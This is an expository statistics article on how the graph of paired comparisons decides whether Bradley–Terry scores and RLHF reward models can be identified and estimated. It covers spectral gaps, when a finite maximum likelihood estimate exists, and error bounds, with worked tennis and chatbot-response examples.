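# How the graph of paired comparisons determines whether rankings and rewards can be recovered

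## What is a comparison graph, and how are scores estimated from it?

A paired comparison records which of two options is better, or which of them won. An option can be anything that someone compares, such as a player, a product, an action, or a response to a prompt. Statisticians collect many such comparisons to place a set of options on one scale, usually because nobody can measure the options directly. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses from chess and college sports to wine tasting, university rankings and the development of large language models.

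In many of these applications, some pairs of options are never compared, and the rest are compared different numbers of times. The comparison graph has a dot for each option and a line between every two options that someone has compared. Its shape determines whether the comparisons can place all the options on one scale and, if so, how accurately.

Three tennis players, A, B and C, play twelve matches. A and B play each other eight times, and A wins six. C plays each of them twice, winning one match and losing one against each. The problem is to estimate how strong each player is and how certain we can be about C.

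The second example comes from language models. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots in response to the same prompt, and asks which is better. There is no answer key, but a reader can still choose, and a developer who collects thousands of such choices can try to estimate a score for each response.

### From comparisons to scores

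The usual route from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. Each option i has an unknown score u_i, and the probability that i wins against j (or that a judge prefers i to j) is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2.94 gives 0.95. Ernst Zermelo developed the model for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

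Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite against C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite against C. As Hamilton and colleagues recount, I. J. Good derived the model from this rule in 1955. The graph matters because the rule gives odds between two options that no one has compared directly, as long as a chain of compared pairs links them.

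The main alternative comes from Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which set out a law for psychological measurement. The version in common use replaces the logistic curve above with the cumulative normal distribution. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

Both models depend on the scores only through their differences. Adding 100 to every player's score leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of match results can distinguish the scores (0.5, −0.5, 0) from (100.5, 99.5, 100). One additive constant is therefore always arbitrary, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) both fix it by requiring the scores to sum to zero. The unit of the scores is not arbitrary, because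 doubling all the scores would change the predicted probabilities.

To estimate the scores, let n_ij be the number of comparisons between i and j, and w_ij the number of those that i won. If the outcomes are independent, the logarithm of the probability of the observed results is

ℓ(u) = Σ [ w_ij log p_ij + (n_ij − w_ij) log(1 − p_ij) ],

with the sum running once over each pair. This function of the scores is the log-likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of scores, summing to zero, at which it is largest; in other words, the scores under which the observed outcomes are most probable.

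Setting the derivatives of ℓ to zero shows that, at the MLE, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins. Tennis players A, B and C have 7, 3 and 2 wins, which gives scores of about 0.47, −0.47 and 0. These scores imply that A beats B with probability 0.72, a little below the 0.75 of their eight matches that A won, because the estimate also uses the matches against C. C won half the matches against each of them, which suggests that A and B are closer in strength than their own matches indicate.

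### Reward models

A reward model assigns a score to a response to a prompt. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model and fitting the whole model to human comparisons by maximum likelihood. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect these comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model to produce responses with high reward (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Its reward for a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the language model's probability of that response to a fixed reference model's probability of it.

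*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also uses the Bradley–Terry model. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the researchers fitted a reward function to their answers. The paper likens differences in reward to differences in chess players' Elo ratings, which estimate the probability that one player beats the other. The comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant, so the researchers shifted the rewards to have a mean of zero.

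With many prompts, each prompt has its own free constant, because judges compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, since both give the same choice probabilities. We can use the comparisons to rank two goldfish poems, but without further assumptions we can't tell whether the better poem has a higher reward than a good answer to a tax question.

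### The graph as a matrix

The comparison graph shows who played whom in the tennis results, but not who won. It has three nodes, and its edges have weights of 8 (between A and B), 2 (between A and C) and 2 (between B and C).

The Laplacian, written L, is the same graph in the form of a matrix. Each option's total number of comparisons stands on the diagonal, and minus the count for each pair stands off it:

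| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | −2 |
| B | −8 | 10 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The reason for this arrangement appears when one multiplies the matrix by a vector x, with one number per option, from both sides. A single match between A and B adds 1 to the diagonal entries of A and B and −1 to the two entries where they cross. Its contribution to the product x'Lx is therefore x_A² + x_B² − 2x_A x_B, which is (x_A − x_B)². Adding up all the matches gives

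x'Lx = Σ n_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

which for the three players is 8(x_A − x_B)² + 2(x_A − x_C)² + 2(x_B − x_C)². If x stands for a change in the scores, the product measures how much the change alters the differences between compared options, with more weight on pairs that met more often.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A sum of squares with positive weights cannot be negative, so L has no negative eigenvalues. If x is constant, with the same number for every option, every difference in the sum is zero. Each row of L also sums to zero, so Lx = 0, and the constant vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. This eigenvector corresponds to the free additive constant, since adding the same number to every score changes nothing observable.

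The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ2, is the smallest value that x'Lx can take when the entries of x sum to zero and their squares sum to one. It is also called the algebraic connectivity or the spectral gap. For the tennis players the eigenvalues are 0, 6 and 18, so λ2 is 6. The eigenvector for 6 is (1, 1, −2), which raises A and B together and lowers C. The eigenvector for 18 is (1, −1, 0), which separates A from B. The comparisons therefore constrain the gap between A and B far more tightly than the position of C relative to them, because A and B played each other eight times and C played four matches in total. If the twelve matches had been spread evenly, four to a pair, both non-zero eigenvalues would be 12. If C had never played, λ2 would be zero, as it is for every disconnected graph.

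Papers scale the Laplacian differently, which makes their formulas easy to misread. Shah and colleagues divide the counts by the total number of comparisons, as do Bong and Rinaldo. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses the counts themselves. The notation also differs, since n is the number of comparisons in the first two papers and the number of options in the third. Below, m is the number of options and n is the total number of comparisons. L is the Laplacian built from the unscaled counts, and λ2 is its second-smallest eigenvalue. The scaled Laplacian is L/n, and its second-smallest eigenvalue is written λ2(L/n).

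If the tennis players go through their whole programme ten times, λ2 rises from 6 to 60, while λ2(L/n) stays at 0.5 because it depends only on how the comparisons are spread over the pairs. The maximum of λ2(L/n) also falls as options are added. The eigenvalues of L/n sum to 2 and one of them is zero, so λ2(L/n) is at most 2/(m − 1), which it reaches when every pair meets equally often. This maximum is 1 for three players and about 0.02 for a hundred, so a small scaled value need not indicate a badly designed set of comparisons.

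### Fisher information

The Laplacian counts every match equally, but some matches are more informative than others. If C loses to A 95 times in 100, one more defeat barely narrows down the gap between their scores. The Fisher information matrix accounts for this by describing how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the true scores. A small change in the scores makes the results much less probable where the curve is sharp, while quite different scores fit almost equally well where it is flat.

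For one comparison, the second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the score difference is −p(1 − p), whichever option wins. Summing over all comparisons gives, up to sign, a matrix of the same form as L, but with each pair weighted by n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij) instead of n_ij. Bong and Rinaldo use this reweighted Laplacian, divided by n, instead of the plain one so that their results also cover options of very unequal strength.

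The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so one match between equals gives slightly more information than five matches with a 95% favourite. If the three players are equally strong, the Fisher information matrix is L/4 and its second-smallest eigenvalue is 1.5. If A and B are equally strong but each beats C with probability 0.95, the eigenvalue drops to 0.285, even though the comparison graph is the same. So λ2 of the plain Laplacian is a good guide to precision only when the scores of compared options are reasonably close. Many error bounds therefore include an assumption about the dynamic range, the difference between the highest and the lowest true score.

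### Identification and estimation error

The scores are identifiable if unlimited data on the pairs that already meet would determine them, apart from the free constant. If the tennis players kept to their current pairings indefinitely, the share of matches that A wins against B would settle at the true probability, and the logarithm of the odds would then give the exact difference between their scores. The same holds for the other two pairs, and any two of the three differences would be enough, since the third follows by addition. Identifiability depends only on which pairs meet, so it doesn't matter that C has played A twice while A has played B eight times. If C played no one, the scores would not be identifiable.

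How far the estimates are likely to be from the true scores depends on the match counts and, through the factor p(1 − p), on the scores themselves. With enough data, quadrupling the number of matches in the same proportions roughly halves the typical error. With a small sample, there may be no finite estimate at all. If C had lost all four matches, the likelihood would keep rising as C's score fell towards minus infinity, so no finite MLE would exist, although the scores would still be identifiable. Bong and Rinaldo treat this problem separately from non-identifiability, because more matches between the same pairs can produce a finite MLE but can't make unidentifiable scores identifiable.

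The benefit of more data also depends on which items are compared. If A and B played eight hundred matches instead of eight, we could estimate the gap between them very precisely, but λ2 would remain at 6 because C's position would still depend on four matches. One extra match for C against each of A and B would raise λ2 to 9.

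## When do comparisons determine a reward at all?

With unlimited data, comparisons determine all the scores up to one added constant exactly when the comparison graph is connected. If the graph has several components, each has its own free constant, so we cannot rank options in different components against each other. With a finite number of comparisons, a connected graph is necessary but not sufficient. The maximum likelihood estimate is finite only if, however we split the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other at least once.

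### Unlimited data

Take four responses to one prompt: A, B, C and D. Judges compare A with B and C with D as often as we like, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. A beats B 88% of the time, and C beats D 73% of the time. The logarithm of the odds is the difference in scores, so A leads B by 2 and C leads D by 1. Many sets of scores have these two gaps, including the following:

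| | A | B | C | D | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | A |
| Second set | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | C |

Both sets sum to zero and give the same probabilities for the two pairs that the judges compare, so more comparisons of those pairs can't distinguish between the sets. The sets give different probabilities for every other pair. The probability that A beats C is 0.62 under the first set and 0.18 under the second, which ranks even D, the loser of its pair, above A.

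In any comparison graph, if a chain of compared pairs links i to j, then u_i − u_j is the sum of the differences along the chain, so unlimited data determine it. If no chain links them, they lie in different components. Every compared pair lies inside a single component, so adding a constant t to every score in i's component changes neither the score differences between compared options nor their choice probabilities. But it changes u_i − u_j by t, so the data cannot determine that difference. A graph with c components therefore leaves exactly c constants free. One is the harmless overall constant, and the other c − 1 determine how the components rank against each other.

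The Laplacian gives the same count. If Lx = 0, then x'Lx = Σ n_ij (x_i − x_j)² is also zero, so x_i = x_j for every compared pair and x is constant on each component. Conversely, if x is constant on each component, then Lx = 0, because entry i of Lx is Σ_j n_ij (x_i − x_j) and every term is zero. The null space of L, which is the set of solutions of Lx = 0, therefore consists of exactly the vectors that are constant on each component. It has dimension c, so L has the eigenvalue zero c times, and λ2 is zero exactly when there are two or more components. The Fisher information matrix has the same null space, because its extra factor p(1 − p) is positive for every pair.

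If judges compare each of the two pairs of responses ten times, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 20 and 20. Adding one comparison between A and C connects the graph and raises λ2 to 0.95. Repeating that comparison indefinitely would reveal the gap between A and C, and adding the gaps within the two pairs would then give the gap between B and D.

Connecting m options takes at least m − 1 compared pairs, far fewer than the total number of pairs. *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Xu and Yang, 2011) cites a 1972 study of 60 occupation names that used 90 comparisons, where a complete design would have needed 1,770. In principle, 59 would have been enough for identification if they linked all the names. Even 1,711 pairs would not have been enough to place every name if they were all the pairs among 59 of the names, because none would involve the sixtieth.

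An analyst can always fix the free constants by convention, but this adds no information. A connected graph needs only one such rule. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, consider rules that set a weighted sum of the scores to zero, such as a zero sum over all options or a zero score for one reference option. Any such rule fixes the constant unless its weights sum to zero. A graph with c components needs c rules, and c − 1 of them amount to the analyst choosing how the components rank against each other.

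The separate constant for each prompt doesn't harm a reward model, because the model only has to rank responses to the same prompt against each other. But when the responses to a single prompt fall into several components, as A, B, C and D do, the data don't determine which response is best. A policy trained on the rewards then reflects whatever arbitrary choice the fitting procedure made.

### A penalty hides the gap

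Fitting procedures do usually make such a choice, and they rarely announce it. A common one is to subtract a squared penalty from the log-likelihood and maximise

ℓ(u) − (μ/2) Σ u_i²,

where μ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. This function always has exactly one maximum, even when the graph is disconnected, so the software returns a full ranking without any warning.

The ranking between components comes entirely from the penalty. Adding t to every score in a component leaves ℓ unchanged, while the component's share of the penalty becomes (μ/2) Σ (u_i + t)². This share is smallest when t is minus the component's average score. The penalised estimate therefore gives every component an average score of zero, however small μ is and however much data there is.

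In the example, as the number of comparisons grows, the estimate approaches the first row of the table, with A at 1, C at 0.5, D at −0.5 and B at −1. If the true scores are those in the second row, the correct order is C, D, A, B, but the estimate puts A first because A's only opponent was very poor. Centring is sensible if the components are random samples from the same pool of options, since their averages should then be similar, but not if, say, one pair of responses came from a stronger language model than the other.

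### Finite data

Han and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of options, the MLE converges to the true scores if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every edge grows without limit.

With limited data, a finite MLE can fail to exist even in a connected graph if the results are one-sided. An undefeated option has no finite estimate because raising its score always improves the fit. Similarly, if tennis player C had lost all four matches, lowering C's score would always have improved the fit.

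A group of responses can cause the same problem. Suppose we add a comparison between A and C to the earlier example, and A beats B in two of three comparisons, C beats D in two of three, and A beats C in their only one. The comparison graph is now connected, and every response has at least one win and one loss, but neither C nor D has beaten A or B. Raising the scores of A and B together makes A's win over C more probable without changing the probabilities within each pair, so fitting the model widens the gap between the pairs indefinitely. In the limit, the model predicts that D has no chance against B, based on a single comparison between A and C.

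The outcome graph has an arrow from i to j whenever option i has beaten option j at least once. It is strongly connected if one can follow the arrows from any option to any other. Equivalently, for every split of the options into two non-empty groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. The MLE exists, and is finite and unique, exactly when the outcome graph is strongly connected. This condition goes back to Zermelo's 1929 paper *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("The calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem in probability theory"). The mathematician Lester Ford derived it again in 1957, apparently without knowing of the earlier paper.

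One half of the proof generalises the example. Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that if one group wins every comparison with the rest, raising all of its scores by the same amount always increases the likelihood, so no maximum exists. If the two groups are never compared with each other, the same change leaves the likelihood unchanged, so no maximum is unique.

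For the other half, suppose that the outcome graph is strongly connected, and move the scores in some direction x that is not the same for every option. Let T be the set of options whose scores rise fastest. Strong connection means that some option i outside T has beaten some option j in T. As we move along x, j's score minus i's grows without bound, so the model's probability for i's observed win falls to zero and the logarithm of that probability falls to minus infinity. Every term of the log-likelihood is at most zero, so no other term can offset this, and ℓ falls to minus infinity in every direction that changes the differences between scores. A concave function with this property has a maximum at a finite point. The maximum is unique because, in a connected graph, the log-likelihood curves strictly downwards in these directions.

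Preference data for language models often fail this test when each response gets its own score. If a reader compares two poems once, the outcome graph has a single arrow, and the winner's fitted score grows without limit. A different condition applies to a reward model that shares parameters across prompts.

### How likely is a finite estimate?

One can check strong connection only after the results are in, so someone planning the comparisons wants to know beforehand how likely it is. With two options, it fails if the same option wins every comparison. If one option wins 95% of the time, the chance that it wins every comparison is 36% after 20 comparisons and 0.6% after 100. With many options, many groups might go unbeaten, and the probability of strong connection depends on the whole graph.

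Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that covers any comparison graph. Let F be the Fisher information matrix and F/n the information per comparison. If

λ2(F/n) ≥ 2 log m / n,

then the outcome graph fails to be strongly connected with probability at most 2/√m. Multiplying both sides by n gives the simpler form λ2(F) ≥ 2 log m. For 100 options, λ2(F) must be at least 9.2, and the bound on the probability of failure is 20%. If all the scores are equal, F is L/4, so the Laplacian's own λ2 must be at least 37.

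The proof adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fail. Take a group S of k options. The probability that S wins every comparison against the remaining options is the product of the individual winning probabilities. Since −log p is at least p(1 − p), this product is at most exp(−Σ n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij)), where the sum runs over pairs with i in S and j outside it. The sum is also the value of x'Fx when x is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, and this value is at least λ2(F) k(m − k)/m. There are C(m, k) groups of size k, so

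P(no finite MLE) ≤ Σ C(m, k) exp(−λ2(F) k(m − k)/m),

with k running from 1 to m − 1. Single options that win or lose everything account for most of the sum. With 100 options and λ2(F) = 9.2, it comes to about 2%, much less than the 20% in the theorem. Bong and Rinaldo's published proof instead uses Bernstein's inequality, a general bound on sums of random variables, with a constant that is too large. The argument above avoids that step and gives their stated bound for seven or more options.

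The theorem reproduces earlier results for particular graphs. Let M be the odds that the strongest option beats the weakest, which is the exponential of the dynamic range. Every factor p(1 − p) is then at least M/(1 + M)², so λ2(F) is at least M/(1 + M)² times λ2. If every pair meets r times, λ2 is rm, and the condition holds whenever

rm · M/(1 + M)² ≥ 2 log m.

For large M the fraction is close to 1/M, so M may grow almost as fast as m/log m. Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao, who studied this design in 1999, assumed that M grows more slowly than the square root of m/log m, but according to Bong and Rinaldo their argument also works for the faster rate. With one comparison per pair, the condition allows M to be 8.7 for 100 options and about 540 for 10,000. A larger field can include much weaker players because each has more chances to win.

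In a random graph, each pair meets with probability q, independently of the others, so each option has about mq opponents. If q is at least of order log m/m, roughly what it takes to connect the graph, and each selected pair has a fixed number of comparisons, then λ2 is of order mq. The limit on M then becomes mq/log m instead of m/log m. Han, Ye, Tan and Chen had reached the same rate in 2020 with an analysis specific to random graphs. Designs in which some pairs are much rarer than others need separate treatment.

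Bong and Rinaldo's condition is sufficient but can be far from necessary. For example, 100 equally good options might be split into two groups of 50, with every pair within a group compared once and 20 comparisons between the groups. The MLE fails to exist if one group wins all 20, which happens about twice in a million cases, and failures within a group are rarer still. But λ2(F) is at most 0.2, which follows from using the vector that is 1 on one group and −1 on the other, and the theorem would require more than 900 comparisons between the groups. A small λ2 therefore doesn't prove that the estimate will be infinite, although the estimate may well be inaccurate.

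Simulations by Yan and colleagues show how quickly a finite MLE can cease to exist in a sparse design. They placed about 100 options in groups arranged in a line and compared each pair in the same group or in neighbouring groups once. Each group had the same spread of scores, and they ran each setting 10,000 times. The table gives the share of runs without a finite MLE, with the strength ratios from their study converted into dynamic ranges.

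| Groups | Range 0 | Range 1.2 | Range 2.3 | Range 3.5 | Range 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 36.7% |
| About 10 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 40.5% | 87.9% |
| About 21 | 12.7% | 37.3% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 100% |

The comparison graph is connected in all of these settings, so the scores are identifiable. With 21 groups, each option has few opponents, and almost nine in ten runs fail when the scores have a range of 2.3, which means the strongest option loses to the weakest once in eleven games.

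### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to limit the scores. Shah and colleagues maximise the likelihood only over scores between −B and B, so a maximum always exists. For two poems and one comparison, the winner gets B and the loser −B, so the estimated gap is 2B whatever the true gap is. Bong and Rinaldo, who take a different approach, object that analysts seldom know a suitable B. The limit also doesn't help when the graph is disconnected. With B = 3, both rows of the earlier table are allowed and fit equally well.

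A squared penalty on the scores always gives a finite and unique answer. It is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that each score comes from a normal distribution centred at zero, and then reporting the most probable scores given the data. This is often reasonable for an undefeated option in a connected graph, because the data show that the option is good and the penalty keeps its score finite. However, the strength of the penalty determines how far its score is above the others.

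A full Bayesian analysis reports the whole distribution of the scores given the data, instead of a single best value. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Zermelo's paper, points out that this avoids the difficulties maximum likelihood has when some players have won all their games or some groups have never met. The analysis still leaves uncertainty about how groups that have never met compare, and the distribution shows it. Suppose that the score of each of the four responses has a normal prior with standard deviation 1. The comparisons within pairs carry no information about the average score of either pair, so the difference between the two averages keeps its prior standard deviation of 1 however many comparisons are collected. With unlimited data, the posterior probability that A is better than C is 69%. If the prior standard deviation is 10 instead, the probability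 is 52%. An analyst who varies the prior in this way will notice that the data do not determine the answer.

Another remedy is to add fictitious results. In 2000, Gregory Conner and Christopher Grant proposed adding a small number ε of wins in each direction to every pair of options. This always makes the outcome graph strongly connected, but it also links options that nobody has compared. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, uses the results in which A beat C once to show that the choice of ε can change the ranking. With ε = 0.1 the ranking is A, B, C, D, but with ε = 0.5 C moves ahead of B. Yan therefore adds the fictitious wins only to pairs that have been compared. The resulting estimate exists and is unique exactly when the comparison graph is connected. The method handles one-sided results and, unlike the squared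 penalty, still fails when the data cannot link two groups, as it should.

In Yan's example the ranking is now A, B, C, D for every ε, but the gaps still depend on ε. The adjusted record between A and C is 1 + ε wins for A and ε for C, so the estimated odds that A beats C are 11 to 1 for ε = 0.1 and 3 to 1 for ε = 0.5.

The ranking can depend on ε even when the comparison graph is connected, contrary to Yan's conjecture. Suppose A beats B in ten games out of eleven and beats C in their only game. The estimated odds for A are (10 + ε)/(1 + ε) against B and (1 + ε)/ε against C, which are equal at ε = 1/8. Below that value B ranks above C, and above it C ranks above B. Yan suggests setting ε to √((log m)/m), which is about 0.6 for three options, or to some other value below 1, and both rankings occur in that range. The data leave the order of B and C ambiguous because C's single defeat is little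 evidence of how bad C is.

The choice of prior on the strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, can also change the ranking. In the example with four responses, Yan tried gamma priors with five different settings. Three of them ranked B above C, and the two most concentrated priors ranked C above B.

These choices matter in ordinary data sets. In the 2008 regular season of the National Football League, each of the 32 teams met only 13 others, and the Detroit Lions won no games. Maximum likelihood would place them infinitely far below everyone else. Yan added 0.329 wins to each side of every pair that had met and used a model that also allows for ties and home advantage. This gave the Lions an estimated strength of 0.199, compared with 0.265 for the next-weakest team, the St. Louis Rams. The Lions rank last because of their results, but the modest size of their gap to the Rams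 is largely due to the added wins.

One can also add nothing and report only what the likelihood determines, as Zermelo did in his original paper. According to Glickman, Zermelo split a tournament into the largest groups whose results are strongly connected, where a group may be a single player, and estimated the strengths within each group separately. If one group has beaten another and never lost to it, the ratio of the weaker group's strengths to the stronger group's goes to zero. Whelan describes an efficient way to sort all pairs of options by whether the ratio of their ratings is finite, zero, infinite or undetermined, and to calculate only the finite ratios. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses a related procedure based on graph theory and treats the infinite estimates as a case of a known problem in logistic regression.

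The arrows of the outcome graph show which case applies. If paths run both from i to j and from j to i, the estimated gap is finite. If a path runs only from i to j, the estimate places i infinitely far above j. If there is no path in either direction, the likelihood does not determine the gap, which can happen even when the comparison graph is connected. For example, if A has beaten both B and C, and neither has played anyone else, the likelihood places both below A but does not determine which of them is better. More games against A would eventually determine this, because A would lose some of them.

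This approach makes no assumption beyond the Bradley–Terry model, but it gives only a partial ranking, and a single result can produce an infinite gap. For the four responses, it puts A and B above C and D because A beat C once. If the true probability of that win was 0.5, the approach was equally likely to put C and D above A and B.

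## How does the spectral gap limit the overall error?

The total squared error is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the estimated and true scores. In a connected graph, its expected value is at most a constant times m/λ2, or m/(n λ2(L/n)) in terms of the scaled Laplacian. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons and rises as the spectral gap shrinks. Shah and colleagues proved this upper limit, along with lower limits that no method can beat. The upper limit is valid but often far too high, because it is calculated as if every kind of error were as hard to detect as the hardest one.

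### What the bounds assume

The bounds apply to a fixed design, in which someone chooses the pairs and the number of comparisons before seeing any results. The probability that i beats j is G((u_i − u_j)/σ), where G is a known increasing function and σ is a known noise level. G must satisfy G(−x) = 1 − G(x), so that the order of the two options doesn't matter. It must also be strongly log-concave, meaning that the second derivative of −log G is at least some γ > 0 over the whole range of possible score differences. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both meet these conditions, and we can take σ = 1 for Bradley–Terry.

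The true scores must also lie between −B and B for a known B, and the estimate is the MLE restricted to this range. In the Bradley–Terry model, the second derivative of −log G is p(1 − p), so its smallest value, γ, occurs at a score difference of 2B. γ is 0.105 for B = 1 and 0.018 for B = 2, and it shrinks towards zero as B grows.

Without a limit on the scores, the worst-case expected error is infinite. In n comparisons there is a chance of at least 1 in 2^n that the better option wins every time. Such results fit any large multiple of the true scores at least as well as the true scores, so we can't use them to determine how far apart the scores are.

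### From curvature to an error bound

For the Bradley–Terry model, the argument is roughly as follows. Let Δ be the vector of errors, the estimated scores minus the true scores, and let g be the gradient of the log-likelihood at the true scores. Entry i of g is the number of comparisons that option i won minus its expected number of wins, so g is pure noise.

In any direction x, the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least γ x'Lx, because each comparison contributes p(1 − p)(x_i − x_j)² and p(1 − p) is never below γ. Between the true scores and the estimate, the slope in the direction Δ therefore falls by at least γ Δ'LΔ. The slope is g'Δ at the true scores. At the estimate it can't be negative, since moving back towards the true scores would then raise the likelihood. So

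γ Δ'LΔ ≤ g'Δ.

The next step uses the pseudo-inverse L†, which has the same eigenvectors as L but replaces each non-zero eigenvalue by its reciprocal. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g'Δ ≤ √(g'L†g) √(Δ'LΔ), and hence Δ'LΔ ≤ g'L†g/γ². The covariance matrix of g is the Fisher information matrix, which is at most L/4. The expected value of g'L†g is therefore at most (m − 1)/4, a quarter for each non-zero eigenvalue of L, and

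E[Δ'LΔ] ≤ (m − 1)/(4γ²).

The spectral gap enters only now. The entries of Δ sum to zero, so Δ'LΔ is at least λ2 ΣΔ_i², and

E[ΣΔ_i²] ≤ (m − 1)/(4γ² λ2) = (m − 1)/(4γ² n λ2(L/n)).

The factor 1/(4γ²) is 23 for B = 1 and 801 for B = 2. The bound is therefore a better guide to how the error changes with the graph and the number of comparisons than to the error's size.

Part of this factor arises because the argument allows every compared pair to differ by as much as 2B. Bong and Rinaldo prove an error bound for the ordinary MLE that doesn't require knowing B. Their bound depends on κ, the largest possible ratio of x'Lx to x'Fx, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Only the gaps between compared options affect κ. Suppose ten players are ranked by strength, each plays only their neighbours in the ranking, and neighbours differ by 1. The dynamic range is 9, so B must be at least 4.5 and 1/γ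 is about 8,100. But κ is only 5.1, because compared players differ by only 1.

### Accurate predictions, inaccurate scores

Dividing Δ'LΔ by n gives the average, over all the comparisons, of the squared error in the score difference between the two options. By the inequality for Δ'LΔ, the expected value of this average is at most (m − 1)/(4γ²n), whatever the graph. Shah and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order m/n, so this error has the same order for every connected graph. For example, if ten players meet only their neighbours, we can predict new matches between neighbours about as well as a full tournament would let us predict matches across all pairs.

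For this reason, good predictions on held-out comparisons don't show that the scores are right. Suppose ten equally good options are split into two groups of five. Every pair within a group is compared equally often, and only one pair links the groups. If the estimate puts the whole first group 2 points above the second, then the estimated probability that an option from the first group beats one from the second is 0.88, when it should be 0.5. The estimate is wrong for 25 of the 45 possible pairs, but for only one of the 21 pairs that are compared.

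If the held-out comparisons come from the same 21 pairs, only one in 21 crosses between the groups. The average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) rises only from 0.69 to 0.71, which a developer could easily overlook. A test on randomly chosen pairs would reveal the problem, since more than half of them cross between the groups.

### Errors that no method can avoid

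Shah and colleagues also show that, for every graph and given enough comparisons, any method has an expected total squared error of at least order m²/n for some set of scores between −B and B. The complete graph, in which every pair is compared equally often, attains this order because its λ2(L/n) is 2/(m − 1), which makes the upper bound also of order m²/n.

For poorly connected graphs, a stronger lower bound follows from the reciprocals of the small eigenvalues. It implies that the error is at least of order 1/(n λ2(L/n)), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of m. A small spectral gap therefore always increases the error to some extent, but λ2 alone determines the size of the error only to within a factor of order m.

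The proof constructs sets of scores that are far apart but give the observed results nearly the same probability. For the two linked groups, suppose that judges compare each of the 21 pairs ten times, and that either all ten options have a score of 0, or each option in the first group has a score of 0.2 and each in the second −0.2. The 200 comparisons within groups have the same probabilities in both cases, so only the ten comparisons between groups can help tell the cases apart. The first group's option wins each of these with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, even the best rule for guessing between them is wrong 37% of the time. The total squared difference between the two sets of scores is 0.4, close to 1/λ2, which is 0.34.

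### Four graphs with ten options

In a simpler model, we can see how far the λ2 bound overstates the error. Each comparison in this model gives the score difference plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Shah and colleagues show that the lowest achievable worst-case error is of the same order as σ²/n times the trace of the pseudo-inverse of L/n. The expected error of ordinary least squares is exactly σ²/n times this trace. The trace is the sum of the reciprocals of the non-zero eigenvalues, one for each direction of error, whereas m/λ2(L/n) uses the largest reciprocal for every direction.

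The table gives both quantities for ten options, with the comparisons spread evenly over the pairs in the graph. In the star, one option is compared with each of the others. In the path, the options are arranged in a line and each is compared only with its neighbours.

| Graph | Compared pairs | λ2(L/n) | m/λ2(L/n) | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 45 | 0.222 | 45 | 41 |
| Star | 9 | 0.111 | 90 | 73 |
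| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 21 | 0.0142 | 704 | 103 |
| Path | 9 | 0.0109 | 919 | 149 |

Both columns put the graphs in the same order, but the ratios between them are larger under m/λ2(L/n). By that measure, the path is 20 times as bad as the complete graph, compared with 3.7 times by the trace. For the two joined groups, the ratios are 16 and 2.5. The graph of two joined groups has only one small eigenvalue, which corresponds to raising one group and lowering the other. Its reciprocal accounts for 70 of the 103 in the trace, and the other eight directions together add about 33. The λ2 bound is larger because it counts roughly 70 for each of those eight directions as well.

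The overstatement grows with the number of options. For two groups of 50 joined by one pair, m/λ2(L/n) is about 6.4 million and the trace is about 68,000. For a path of 100 options, m/λ2(L/n) is about 10 million and the trace is about 165,000.

The star and the path both use nine pairs, so the number of different pairs does not explain the difference between them. In the star, any two options are at most two comparisons apart. Comparing the two ends of the path means adding nine estimated differences, along with their errors.

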